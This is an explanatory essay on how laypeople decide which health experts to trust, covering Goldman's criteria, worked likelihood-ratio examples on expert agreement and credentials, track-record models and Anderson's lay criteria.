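# How Laypeople Decide Whom to Trust on Health Claims They Cannot Verify

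## What a layperson can and cannot check in a health claim

Laypeople, meaning people who lack the knowledge to judge a field's claims directly, get most of their health beliefs from other people. They cannot rerun the trials, but they can decide whom to believe. Philosophers, psychologists and media researchers have studied how laypeople make that decision and how well it turns out.

Suppose a man in a white coat recommends a supplement for high blood pressure in an online video. He gives his name, mentions a clinical trial and points to a link to a shop. In ten minutes, a viewer can look for his name in a medical register and follow the link to find out whether he owns the shop. The name is less reliable than it used to be, since software can now produce a doctor who does not exist. But the viewer cannot tell whether the trial supports the claim, because she would need to know whether it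 was large enough, whether its comparison group was fair, and whether other trials found no effect.

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, distinguishes esoteric statements from exoteric ones. Esoteric statements belong to the field of expertise, and a novice, his term for a layperson, cannot tell from personal knowledge whether they are true. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and a novice may be able to check them. For example, "This man owns the company" is exoteric, while "This capsule lowers blood pressure" is esoteric, even though it is easy to understand. Goldman notes that novices cannot assess some statements because they don't know the vocabulary, but that they can understand others perfectly well and still be unable to assess them.

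Plain wording can even make matters worse. *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes research suggesting that easy-to-read science writing leads readers to overestimate their understanding of the topic. Even a viewer who found the trial and believed every number in it would, as a novice, struggle to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion and know few of the objections a specialist would raise.

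### Judging the speaker instead

If the viewer believes the capsule works because the man says so, she is relying on testimony. Philosophers use the word for any claim that someone accepts on another's say-so, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* explains that the claim need not be made in court. Relying on testimony is neither unusual nor lazy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* counts much of what anyone knows about history, science and politics as knowledge from testimony.

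The man in the video is a putative expert, someone who comes across as an expert but may not be one. Goldman uses the qualifier because the novice doesn't yet know whether a self-proclaimed expert is a real one.

Laypeople can use what they already know to judge a health claim, or they can judge the character of the person making it. *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information* (König and Jucks, 2019) calls these first-hand and second-hand evaluation. Second-hand evaluation is often more feasible because judging a claim about a capsule takes pharmacology and statistics, while most adults have learned to judge people by dealing with salesmen, show-offs and well-meaning relatives. They don't need a degree to see that someone who earns money on every bottle has a reason to praise it, and Goldman counts a speaker's interests among the more accessible facts a novice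 can find out.

Some evidence suggests that people are decent at part of this task. WAMC's *we may not need an electorate of scientists* (2016) discusses a study by the psychologists Bromme and Thomm and concludes that people with little knowledge of a science still know whom to ask. It also cautions that the participants were university students and that real controversies tend to have relevant experts on both sides, so picking the right specialty does not settle the dispute.

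First-hand evaluation can fail even when it seems sensible to the person doing it. In the interviews behind *How do patients with high cardiovascular risk evaluate online health information*, patients read a text that named diabetes as a side effect of statins, the common cholesterol-lowering drugs. Statins do slightly raise the risk of diabetes, but several patients rejected the text as illogical. One explained that "the doctor will not give us medication that will harm us". That patient thought he or she was judging the content, but was relying on trust in doctors and rejected a true statement as a result. Judging a claim's content and deciding whom to trust are hard to separate in practice.

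People have even less information for judging supplements. A woman quoted in *Complementary Medicine Health Literacy among a Population of Older Australians* said of the advertised vitamins and minerals that "lots of us really don't know which one is which". Another resident advised caution about who recommends them.

### Expertise, integrity and benevolence

A speaker can deserve belief on one count and not on another. The man in the coat might know a great deal about blood pressure and lie about it for money. He might be honest and hopelessly out of date. Aristotle already wanted a persuasive speaker to have practical intelligence, virtue and good will, and the standard modern model is not far off. In Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople’s Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, epistemic trustworthiness, or how far a source deserves belief, has these parts:

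- **Expertise:** the source knows the subject.
- **Integrity:** the source is honest and keeps to the standards of the field.
- **Benevolence:** the source has good intentions toward other people.

The three psychologists tested this with a blog post in which an invented scientist, shown in a blurred photograph, reported on an invented drug for sharpening the mind. They had 237 people rate him on eighteen pairs of opposite adjectives. Factor analysis, a method for finding which answers rise and fall together, sorted the ratings into three groups: expertise ("competent", "experienced", "qualified"), integrity ("honest", "sincere") and benevolence ("moral", "considerate"). The psychologists dropped the pair "reliable–unreliable" because it belonged to two groups. Integrity and benevolence were the most closely correlated, at 0.63, while the correlation between expertise and benevolence was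 0.37. Readers therefore seem able to consider a scientist competent without also considering him kind.

A second sample of 345 people fitted the same pattern. The first sample was well educated and had an average age of 25, unlike the typical audience for a blood pressure remedy. More fundamentally, the resulting questionnaire, now common in this field, measures how trustworthy a source *seems*, so a talented fraud would score well on it.

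### What a white coat is worth

People cannot see expertise or honesty directly, so they go by trust cues, which are observable features of a speaker or message that they take as signs of reliability. Examples include a white coat, a title, a confident tone and a university's name. *Identifying trust cues* (Schröder, Brück and Guenther) introduced the term for passages in media content that give audiences a reason to trust science, but it applies equally well to what a speaker wears.

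Online, the better cues are often missing. Hendriks and colleagues note that readers usually can't see the author's face or gestures, and that the author's education and employer may be in a site notice that few people open. Readers then rely on the cues that remain, such as spelling and technical vocabulary.

How much a cue should change a viewer's trust in a speaker depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how often the cue appears with reliable speakers divided by how often it appears with unreliable ones. For example, if 80% of reliable speakers and 20% of unreliable speakers wore a white coat, the coat's likelihood ratio would be 4.

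Likelihood ratio = 0.80 / 0.20 = 4

The viewer multiplies her starting odds by the ratio, which is 4 here. If she began at even odds, 1 to 1, seeing the coat raises them to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Counting gives the same result. Among 100 reliable and 100 unreliable speakers, 80 of the reliable ones and 20 of the unreliable ones wear coats, so 80 of the 100 coat wearers are reliable.

How much the coat should raise a viewer's trust depends heavily on two things the viewer rarely knows, which are how many speakers are reliable and how many of the unreliable ones wear a coat. If only one in five people selling supplements by video is reliable, the odds that a given seller is reliable start at 1 to 4, and the same coat raises them to 1 to 1, an even chance. If 80% of unreliable speakers wear a coat too, the ratio falls to 1 and the coat is worthless as evidence, however strongly it still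 affects the audience. Any cue that is easy to copy has this problem. A coat is easy to buy and a confident tone is easy to adopt, but an entry in a medical register is harder to get, at least for someone who has to appear there under their own name.

### Misplaced trust runs in both directions

A person misplaces her trust when she believes a quack, but also when she dismisses sound advice from her own doctor, which may harm her more. Philosophers have mostly written about the first case. *Misplaced trust in expertise* defines misplaced trust as believing someone because one assumes he is an expert, when he is not a reliable source on the question.

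Researchers who study how people use advice from AI have terms for both errors. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Nothing in the definitions depends on the adviser being a computer, and each yields a simple measure:

- Over-reliance = wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice received
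- Under-reliance = right advice rejected / all right advice received

These measures apply to each piece of advice, while the philosophical definition is about the source. A good doctor who makes an honest mistake is still reliable, so her patient's trust is not misplaced by the philosophical definition. But if he follows the mistaken advice, that counts as over-reliance under these measures.

The white coat example shows how these measures relate to the likelihood ratio. For simplicity, it assumes that reliable speakers are always right and unreliable ones always wrong. With the figures above, a viewer who believes everyone in a coat and nobody else accepts 20% of the wrong advice and rejects 20% of the right advice. If 80% of the unreliable speakers wore coats, her under-reliance would stay at 20%, but her over-reliance would rise to 80%. The rise would come entirely from more unreliable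 speakers wearing coats, since her rule for whom to believe would be the same.

You need both numbers to see how someone is doing. The three imaginary people below each receive 100 answers to yes-or-no health questions, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. Rejecting a wrong answer counts as getting the question right.

| Person | Advice accepted | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Questions right in the end |
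|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Accepts 80 at random (on average) | 80 | 80% | 20% | 68 |
| Accepts only the 80 right answers | 80 | 0% | 0% | 100 |

The second and third people accept the same amount of advice, so an observer who counted only acceptances could not tell them apart. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) formally separates the quantity of reliance from its quality. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) likewise proposes a measure with two dimensions, one for following correct suggestions and one for overriding wrong ones. The table does make rejecting advice look better than it is, because someone who turns down the wrong pill has not necessarily found the right one.

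### Why the level of trust says so little

Surveys often measure how much people trust doctors or scientists in general, but the results are poor evidence of whether people trust the right ones. *Misplaced trust in expertise* cites figures showing that 76% of US adults had good or high confidence in scientists at the beginning of 2016 and 77% in 2021, while false claims about Covid-19 vaccines spread widely during that period. Other surveys it cites do show trust falling. Among the people who promoted these false claims, it lists Luc Montagnier, who shared the 2008 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. Someone who believed him could have had great respect for scientific expertise. The supplement video also depends on that respect, since a white coat would not persuade viewers who despised doctors.

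How much people trust a source also doesn't fully determine whether they rely on it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that over-reliance is a behavior. What people do also depends on how much time and effort they want to save. Schoeffer and colleagues go further and call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence is a factor. Someone who distrusts chatbots may still take advice from one at three in the morning because nobody else is awake.

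A campaign that makes people more suspicious of everyone equally is not clearly a gain, because it reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. Both fall only if people get better at telling good advice from bad, or if someone makes the difference easier to see.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Conceptual analysis like Goldman's can establish what would justify a layperson in believing one expert over another, and which shortcuts fail even in principle. Finding out how many people take those shortcuts requires empirical research.

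Experiments can isolate the effect of a cue. König and Jucks showed 270 German students a forum post about brain scanning, and varied whether its author worked for a university or an industry lobby and whether his language was neutral or gushing. Students were randomly assigned a version, so a difference in ratings larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the wording. But ratings are not a direct measure of behaviour. When Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, gave 1,502 US adults advice that supposedly came from a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT, the participants judged whether a fictional patient should follow it, so their own health was not at stake. An experiment in which all the advice is sound also cannot measure over-reliance.

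Interviews and surveys reveal reasons that no experimenter thought to vary, such as the statin patient's faith that doctors would not prescribe anything harmful. But they record what people believe influences them, which may differ from what actually influences them.

Observing real content shows which trust cues people encounter. Schröder and colleagues found 1,329 trust cues in 158 items from German media, but did not test how the cues affected audiences. Their total also cannot give a likelihood ratio, which requires separate counts for reliable and unreliable speakers. Researchers can observe AI systems by asking them health questions and grading the answers. This measures how often the systems are wrong, but not how many of the errors a user would have believed.

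## Philosophical analysis: Goldman's five kinds of evidence about experts

The problem of telling a real doctor from a fake one goes back at least to ancient Athens. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates imagines a man who can recognise knowledge but knows no medicine. This man might notice that someone knows something, but not what, so he couldn't tell "the pretender in medicine from the true physician". He would have to test the physician on medicine, which he doesn't understand. Socrates concludes that only another physician can tell them apart. Socrates himself passes for a doctor in the dialogue because of a friend's introduction and some talk of a leaf and a charm.

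Most patients are not physicians and have to trust one. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) argued that this trust can be rational. On his account, a patient has a good reason to believe that a drug works if she has a good reason to believe that her doctor has good reasons to believe it, though he did not count this second-hand reason as evidence that the drug works. He also thought it is sometimes rational for a layperson not to think for herself, because the expert is better placed to judge the matter.

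Hardwig called this kind of reliance blind, though in a later paper he once softened it to "at least partially blind". Goldman found the word troubling because a patient whose trust is blind may gain knowledge from her doctor but seems to have no justification for trusting him in particular. He therefore asked whether novices can justifiably believe one putative expert over another while remaining novices. The last condition matters because the patient has to decide about the capsule this week and can't train as a doctor first.

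Scientists can judge one another more easily than novices can judge them. A cardiologist can compare a colleague's claims with what she knows about hearts, while a novice has no opinions about hearts, or none that she trusts. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman asks whether novices can run similar checks on people whose expertise is intellectual.

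Goldman defines experts by their actual knowledge and skill, whatever their reputation. An expert has far more true beliefs about the field than most people, and fewer false ones, and can use this knowledge to answer new questions. Knowing a few more facts than an ignorant public is not enough. Someone who knows every study and argument about a disputed treatment but has drawn the wrong conclusions is an expert only in a weak sense. Novices have trouble spotting such a person, who can discuss the research as fluently as anyone.

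### Why a default right to believe people does not settle disagreements

Some philosophers think that people need no special reason to believe what others tell them. Tyler Burge holds that a person may accept any statement she understands unless she has stronger reasons not to, and Richard Foley defends a similar view. On these views, a viewer has some initial right to believe the man in the white coat who recommends a capsule for high blood pressure, even if she knows nothing about him.

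Goldman does not try to refute this, but he points out that what a listener learns about a speaker can strengthen or destroy the initial right to believe him. For example, if you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic, you may have every right to believe him. You lose that right if you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold.

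Now suppose that the viewer's own doctor tells her that the capsule does nothing. The default right covers both statements equally, but she can't be entitled to believe both, because they contradict each other. Whatever breaks the tie has to come from what she finds out about the two speakers or about other people's opinions. Goldman names five sources of such evidence, without claiming that the list is complete:

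- the arguments that the two experts give
- the agreement of other experts with one side
- appraisals of the two by other experts, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman thinks that a novice can sometimes get somewhere with these, although he concedes that the situations novices face are "often daunting".

### Arguments

Suppose the seller and the doctor debate the capsule on the radio. The seller cites a trial in which blood pressure fell by eight points. The doctor replies that the trial had no comparison group, and the seller answers that three later trials had one. Nearly all of this is esoteric, so the listener cannot judge it from her own knowledge.

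She could still use the debate in two ways. Goldman calls the first direct argumentative justification. The listener comes to believe a conclusion justifiably because she has become justified in believing the premises and that they support it. A novice usually can't do this. In the second, indirect argumentative justification, she sets aside whether the premises are true and watches how the speakers perform. If the doctor rebuts every point the seller makes, and the seller does not rebut the doctor's, the best explanation may be that the doctor knows more. The listener can then infer that the doctor is more likely to be right.

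This partly answers Hardwig. The listener does not share the doctor's reasons for rejecting the capsule, but she has her own reasons to think his are better than the seller's. Hardwig's account of second-hand reasons seems compatible with that.

But a listener can easily misjudge who is winning. She can tell that the seller replied to an objection, but not whether the reply was any good, so a speaker can invent rebuttals without losing credibility with her. Goldman suggests that quick, smooth replies may also indicate mastery, but he considers them a much weaker sign, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. A seller who has recorded forty videos about his capsule will also sound fluent, whether or not it works. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it.

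### Agreement among other experts

The viewer might look for more opinions, though these don't always add evidence. It seems natural to side with a hundred doctors who recommend the capsule over two who reject it, but Goldman gives the counterexample of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has heard the guru's opinion learns nothing further from hearing it repeated by any number of followers.

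He proves this with likelihood ratios, which here compare how often experts believe a claim if it is true and if it is false. Let H be the claim that the capsule works, and let X and Y stand for two experts' believing it. P(X | H) is the probability that the first expert believes H if H is true. The likelihood ratio for one believer is then:

P(X | H) / P(X | not H)

For two believers it is:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H)

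The probability that both believe H is the probability that the first does, multiplied by the probability that the second does given that the first does. The ratio for two believers therefore equals:

[P(X | H) × P(Y | X and H)] / [P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and not H)]

This is the ratio for one believer multiplied by P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H), which measures everything the second expert adds. If Y blindly follows X, Y is certain to agree whether H is true or false, so this factor is 1 and the ratio is the same as for one believer.

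A follower doesn't have to follow the guru blindly for his agreement to be worthless as evidence. He might agree with the guru only 40% of the time, perhaps because he often misses the newsletter. If he is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right, the factor is 0.4/0.4, which is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

For example, suppose an expert has a 0.8 probability of believing H if it is true and a 0.3 probability if it is false, and the patient starts at even odds. The expert's belief has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.3, or 2.67, which moves the patient to odds of 2.67 to 1, a probability of 73%. The table shows what happens when a second person agrees.

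| Who believes the claim | Probability of this if the claim is true | Probability of this if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Patient's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.67 | 73% |
| The expert and a blind follower | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.67 | 73% |
| The expert and a follower who agrees 40% of the time | 0.32 | 0.12 | 2.67 | 73% |
| The expert and a colleague who agrees with 90% of his true beliefs and 60% of his false ones | 0.72 | 0.18 | 4.00 | 80% |
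| Two conditionally independent experts | 0.64 | 0.09 | 7.11 | 88% |

Counting gives the same results. Out of 100 true claims and 100 false ones, the first expert believes 80 of the true claims and 30 of the false ones, so 73% of the claims the expert believes (80 of 110) are true. A second expert who is equally good and works independently also believes 64 of those 80 and 9 of those 30, so 88% of the claims both experts believe (64 of 73) are true.

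Two experts' opinions are conditionally independent when nothing links them except the truth. They may still agree most of the time, because both are often right. Goldman notes that a second opinion adds evidence as long as it is partly independent in this sense, like the colleague's in the table. The colleague could have run a separate trial, or he could have checked the first expert's reasons for flaws the first expert had missed and agreed only when he found none.

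This explains how two experts can outweigh a hundred. Suppose that 99 of the hundred doctors who recommend the capsule blindly follow the other one, a guru with the reliability given above. Suppose also that the two who reject it are each as reliable as the guru and formed their opinions independently. Each rejection has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. Multiplying the guru's 2.67 by 0.29 twice gives 0.22, so the patient should think it only 18% likely that the capsule works.

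The weakness of this source is that patients rarely know which experts are following the opinions of others. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices could assume experts are independent until they have evidence against it. Goldman replied that this assumption is unsafe because people who work in the same field very commonly share influences, such as a third expert they all admire. He allows that scientists' habit of criticising one another may justify presuming some independence. When nearly all scientists agree, he thinks a novice may well be right to go with the majority, but he sees much less reason to trust a narrow majority.

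Experts can also be dependent without ever having met. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, imagines millions of people who determine a chicken's sex by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that they all apply perfectly. They all reach the same verdict, so a million of their verdicts provide no more evidence than one. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, give a similar example in which a person with coeliac disease falls ill after eating a pizza. One analyst tests the pizza for gluten and finds none, while 1,001 others use a different method and find some. Both methods are 95% reliable and perfectly applied. The patient should consider the two results equally likely to be right, because the 1,001 analysts have in effect run a single test.

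Barnett's criterion is whether someone could have predicted the second opinion with certainty from the first. The opinions of ten doctors who look up the same guideline are almost that predictable, so a patient mainly learns from their agreement what the guideline recommends. That may be an excellent reason to follow the recommendation if a good panel wrote it, but asking the tenth doctor adds little to asking the first.

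Barnett also finds that some agreement is stronger evidence than independent agreement. If two people are each right five times out of six and the second independently agrees with the first, confidence in their answer rises from 83% to 96%. It rises further if the two have complementary skills and so rarely make the same mistakes. A patient might therefore do better to ask a pharmacologist and a statistician than two pharmacologists, if all of them are equally reliable on the question.

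### Followers who choose whom to follow

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman undervalues followers. Coady attributes to Goldman a "non-independence principle", under which a novice who knows that several people's opinions depend entirely on one another should count only one of them. He argues that this principle is not generally true and that Goldman's proof of it relies on an illegitimate assumption.

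People often have good reasons for following someone. In Alves and Posselt's reconstruction of the objection, a weather forecaster says that tomorrow will be cold, and sensible people who know his record believe him. They may be bad at forecasting the weather but good at judging forecasters, so their agreement is some evidence that he is reliable and that tomorrow will be cold. Coady calls this ability to identify experts meta-expertise. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive for climate science, because even if most climate scientists took their view of global warming from a few colleagues, they are well placed to judge which colleagues to believe.

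According to Alves and Posselt, Goldman illegitimately assumes that the probability of the claim stays the same when the novice learns that the follower agrees. But Goldman derives that result from the premise that the follower is equally likely to agree whether the claim is true or false. The objection succeeds against his proof only if Coady's followers fit this premise and their agreement still adds evidence for the claim.

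A worked example suggests that they don't fit it. Suppose a patient thinks it equally likely that Dr X is competent, with the reliability used above, or a quack who believes half of all true claims and half of all false ones. If Dr X believes that the capsule works, the likelihood ratio is the average of 0.8 and 0.5 divided by the average of 0.3 and 0.5:

0.65 / 0.40 = 1.63, which gives a probability of 62%

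A nurse has watched Dr X treat patients for years. She knows nothing about the capsule, but she repeats his opinions 90% of the time if he is competent and 20% of the time if he is a quack. If she agrees with him about the capsule, the ratio becomes:

(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.41 / 0.185 = 2.22, which gives a probability of 69%

The nurse's agreement raises the probability that Dr X is right about the capsule from 62% to 69%, because competent doctors are right more often and she mostly follows competent doctors. From the patient's point of view, she has a 63% chance of agreeing with Dr X if he is right and a 46% chance if he is wrong. Goldman's result does not apply here because it assumes these chances are equal. Coady is right that a follower's opinion can count as evidence even though she takes it entirely from someone else. But Goldman's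 derivation is still valid, because it rules out only followers whose agreement is unrelated to the truth.

Followers also can't add much. If the nurse could recognise competent doctors perfectly, her agreement would make the patient certain that Dr X is competent, and the probability would be 73%, the same as for any single competent expert. A hundred such nurses could not raise it further, while one independent expert as good as Dr X would raise it to 88%.

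Barnett makes a related distinction between a follower's trust and the follower's agreement. In his example, a student, Chad, judges for himself that his classmate Beth is good at logic and then copies her exam answer. If we already know that Chad rates Beth highly, we learn nothing new from the copied answer. We would have the same reason to trust Beth if Chad had missed the exam.

So a follower's opinion is useful evidence only if she is good at choosing whom to follow. Fans who like the seller's manner would follow him whether or not he was competent, so their support is no evidence that he is. Alexandra accepts Coady's argument about experts but rejects his similar defence of rumours for much the same reason. Coady thinks that people filter out implausible rumours before passing them on. Alexandra objects that in a group with shared false beliefs, a false rumour can seem plausible to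 everyone.

### Appraisals and credentials

A patient who can't trace who influenced whom can look up what other experts think of the two speakers. The doctor may have a medical degree and a specialist qualification in cardiology, while the seller has a diploma from a college of natural healing. The patient can check these credentials in minutes and understand them without medical knowledge.

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts. A medical school passes students who have mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental, so a degree shows that the student and the examiners agree on them. A college of natural healing does the same with its own methods and facts. A credential is therefore only as reliable as the institution that awards it, and a patient still has to know which institution to trust. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that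 the real expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt despite the profession's emphasis on credentials.

Even a sound credential supports only some of what its holder says. *What do experts know*, an essay from April 2020, warns that opinions offered as expert often contain elements from outside the expert's field, such as value judgments. For example, a virologist can estimate how much closing schools would slow an infection, but whether that is worth the lost schooling is a value judgment. Credentials are also little help in deciding who is right when both speakers have them, which is common in the disputes that trouble patients most.

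### Interests and biases

The seller earns money on every bottle, and the doctor earns nothing either way. Goldman thinks that if a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the other, and nothing else to go on, she is justified in trusting the unbiased one more. The seller can be biased without lying, since interests can also distort what people sincerely believe.

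Goldman supports this with a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Analyses sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those sponsored by drug companies. Part of the gap could be innocent, for example if companies mostly paid for studies of their most promising drugs.

If the companies had no such excuse, the gap would mean that a favourable company analysis was almost no evidence that a drug was good. Suppose that both groups studied a similar mix of drugs and that the nonprofit analyses were right, so that 38 out of 100 drugs deserved criticism. The company analyses criticised only 5, so at least 33 of the 38 bad drugs, or 87%, went uncriticised. Even if no good drug was criticised, a company analysis without criticism would have a likelihood ratio of 1/0.87, or about 1.15. A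 reader who started out 62% confident that a drug was good would become only 65% confident.

But comparing the speakers' interests often doesn't show which one to trust. The patient's doctor may take fees from the maker of a rival drug. Having an interest also doesn't make someone wrong, since makers of blood pressure tablets that work profit from selling them too. Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares, such as a habit of exaggerating results to attract funding. A patient can't detect such a bias by comparing two members of the field, and their colleagues' agreement and appraisals would be biased in the same way.

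### Track records

Goldman suggests that experts' track records may be a novice's best evidence. At first, using them seems impossible, because a patient who can't judge an expert's medical claims today shouldn't be able to judge the ones he made last year.

Goldman answers that a statement is esoteric only from a particular standpoint, and that standpoint can change. In 2000, only people with special knowledge could judge the claim that there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. On the day itself, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it by looking up. Likewise, a patient can't assess her doctor's claim in January that a certain tablet will bring her blood pressure below 140 by March. In March, she can check it with a home monitor without understanding how the tablet works.

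If the doctor keeps making such predictions correctly, the patient can conclude that he has some knowledge or method that she lacks. Luck is a poor explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right medicine for an illness from tens of thousands. Goldman adds that experts who have proved themselves can train others and vouch for them, which gives novices a reason to trust some people whose records they have never seen. Track records can therefore support the evidence from credentials and expert agreement, which otherwise seems to rest on experts' opinions of one another.

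Goldman concedes that novices can only occasionally learn the track records of the experts in front of them. In medicine, they also have trouble interpreting the records they do have. He says a novice can see that a treated system recovers faster than untreated ones. This is reasonable for cars, but a patient can't see how her own body would have recovered without treatment. Most colds clear up untreated. Blood pressure varies from day to day, so someone who starts taking capsules after an unusually high reading will probably get a lower one next time, even if the capsules do nothing. Preventive drugs are even harder to judge, because a patient can't observe that a drug has prevented her from having a heart attack.

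A good short record is also easy to get by luck. If 1,000 health influencers each make five yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin, about 31 of them will get all five right. Those 31 are the most likely to advertise their records.

### When everyone can see the track records

Goldman's main worry was that track records are hard to obtain and assess. In *Track Records*, Huang used a computer model to study what happens without that problem. In the model, a community of scientists tries to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. That rate stands for any quantity researchers might want to know, such as the proportion of patients who respond to a drug.

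There are six possible answers, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. In each round, every scientist states how likely they think heads is, tosses the coin once, and updates their beliefs, some more accurately than others. The model scores each prediction. For example, a scientist who gives heads a 30% chance scores 0.91 if the coin lands tails and 0.51 if it lands heads. Everyone can see everyone's average score so far.

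Each scientist also consults the colleagues with the best track records, anywhere from the top 5% to the top half of the community, and averages their beliefs. Each then combines this average with their own evidence, using weights that vary from person to person. They don't see the coin tosses behind their colleagues' beliefs.

Huang compared this community with one in which scientists rated one another the same way but formed their beliefs from their own tosses alone. She ran the simulation 600 times, for 100 rounds each. When the scientists ignored one another's opinions, the most highly regarded soon tended to be the most accurate. When they listened to those with the best records, their beliefs became less accurate on average, and being highly regarded was a much weaker sign of being right.

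After a few tosses, some scientists have good records by chance, and everyone listens to them, so their errors spread. By the time the records are long enough to reflect accuracy more than luck, the scientists' beliefs are so similar that their records barely differ. For instance, if the coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who believes the chance of heads is 70% and someone who believes it is 72% will have almost the same score.

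Two changes to the model support this explanation. When the scientists waited until round 51 before listening to anyone, accuracy improved greatly. Reputation briefly became as good a guide as it had been among scientists who worked alone, but it got worse again as opinions converged. When half the scientists chose whom to consult at random, both accuracy and the value of reputation improved, but accuracy rose much less than with waiting, because some scientists were consulting people with poor records.

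Huang's model does not show that a patient would be wrong to rely on a long track record, because it describes scientists judging one another. A patient who checks her doctor's predictions on a home monitor doesn't influence what other doctors believe. The model is more of a problem for Goldman's idea that proven experts can vouch for others. Their recommendations are most useful if the experts with the best reputations are also the most accurate, and in the model, reputation matches accuracy less closely when experts adopt the opinions of those with the best records. A majority formed this way is also weaker evidence for the patient, because its members' opinions are no longer independent.

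It is unclear how far this applies to medicine. The model leaves out much of how real science works, and its scientists can't learn to consult more or fewer colleagues. Huang describes a similar model by Bruner and Holman in which scientists learn slowly, from experience, whom to consult and how many people to trust. The unreliable scientists end up consulting the reliable ones, who continue to make their own observations. The slow start helps because it gives the scientists time to explore before they settle on whom to believe. Huang points out that real researchers often can't wait that long, because experiments are expensive and colleagues expect them to take well-known results into account.

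## Philosophical analysis: whether laypeople can apply the criteria, and whether AI counts as an expert

Goldman thought that novices can sometimes gather useful evidence about experts, but he did not claim that they usually can. Elizabeth Anderson was much more hopeful. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argued that anyone with a high school education and basic web skills can work out which scientists to trust, even on a subject as technical as climate change. She was concerned about democracy, because citizens have a say in policies whose scientific basis they can't check, but patients face the same problem with treatments.

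### Anderson's criteria

Anderson's criteria would have the viewer find out four things about the man selling the blood pressure capsule and the doctor who says it does nothing:

- whether they have the expertise to know
- whether they are honest
- whether they respond to other researchers' evidence and objections, which Anderson calls epistemic responsibility
- whether trustworthy experts have reached a consensus

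Anderson ranks expertise in eight levels. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with a science degree or a professional degree in a distant applied field, scientists with doctorates in other fields, and outside scientists with a relevant skill, such as a statistician checking the field's statistics. The top four levels are people with a doctorate in the field, active researchers, researchers whose findings others build on, and the field's leaders. Anderson thinks the weight of a person's word rises especially steeply over the top three levels. The ranking suits research scientists better than clinicians, since it has no obvious place for a family doctor, whose degree is professional but close to the subject.

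Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, past fraud, cherry-picked data and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. Signs of irresponsibility include avoiding peer review, promoting theories in other fields that the public knows to be baseless, and repeating a claim after someone has refuted it.

Anderson calls this last habit dialogic irrationality, and thinks a layperson can spot it without understanding the subject. Suppose the seller says that no trial has ever found his capsule ineffective, the doctor names one, and the seller repeats his claim. Anyone can see that he has not answered. But if he replies that the trial used the wrong dose, his answer has the form of a rational response, so the listener can't fault him on this criterion even if the dose was right. The test therefore catches only speakers who are too stubborn or careless to prepare a reply.

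Anderson advises laypeople to look for consensus in reviews of the research, surveys of experts and statements by bodies such as national academies of science. They should suspend judgment until a consensus forms, then accept it even if a handful of scientists dissent.

She tested her criteria on global warming, limiting herself to the first few results of a simple Google search and the prominent links from them. Through Wikipedia, she found a survey of research papers in which 75% endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it. Wikipedia also described a petition against the consensus with 31,072 signatures, but only 3,697 signers claimed degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. When *Scientific American* sampled 30 who claimed doctorates in climate science, it found one active researcher.

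Yet polls showed the public moving away from the scientists' view. In 2010, 48% of Americans thought claims about the seriousness of global warming were exaggerated, up from 30% in 2006. Anderson concluded that people can judge experts but are often not inclined to. She blamed misleading media reports, people's tendency to live among and talk to those who share their politics, and their habit of trusting experts whose findings suit their values.

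### Where the criteria are hard to apply

Climate change is a convenient test because many people have already collected the evidence and argued about it online. Medical disputes can be newer and worse documented. In 2015, after Ghana's Food and Drugs Authority had approved trials of Ebola vaccines, the Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences, whose members include eminent scientists, objected that one of the vaccines was unsafe. Both bodies could call on experts, but each spoke as an institution, so a citizen could not easily place the people behind the statements on Anderson's ladder. Most Ghanaians heard about the dispute from radio, television and newspapers, amid rumours that the trials would spread the virus. Parliament suspended the trials and approved them five months later, but they never took place.

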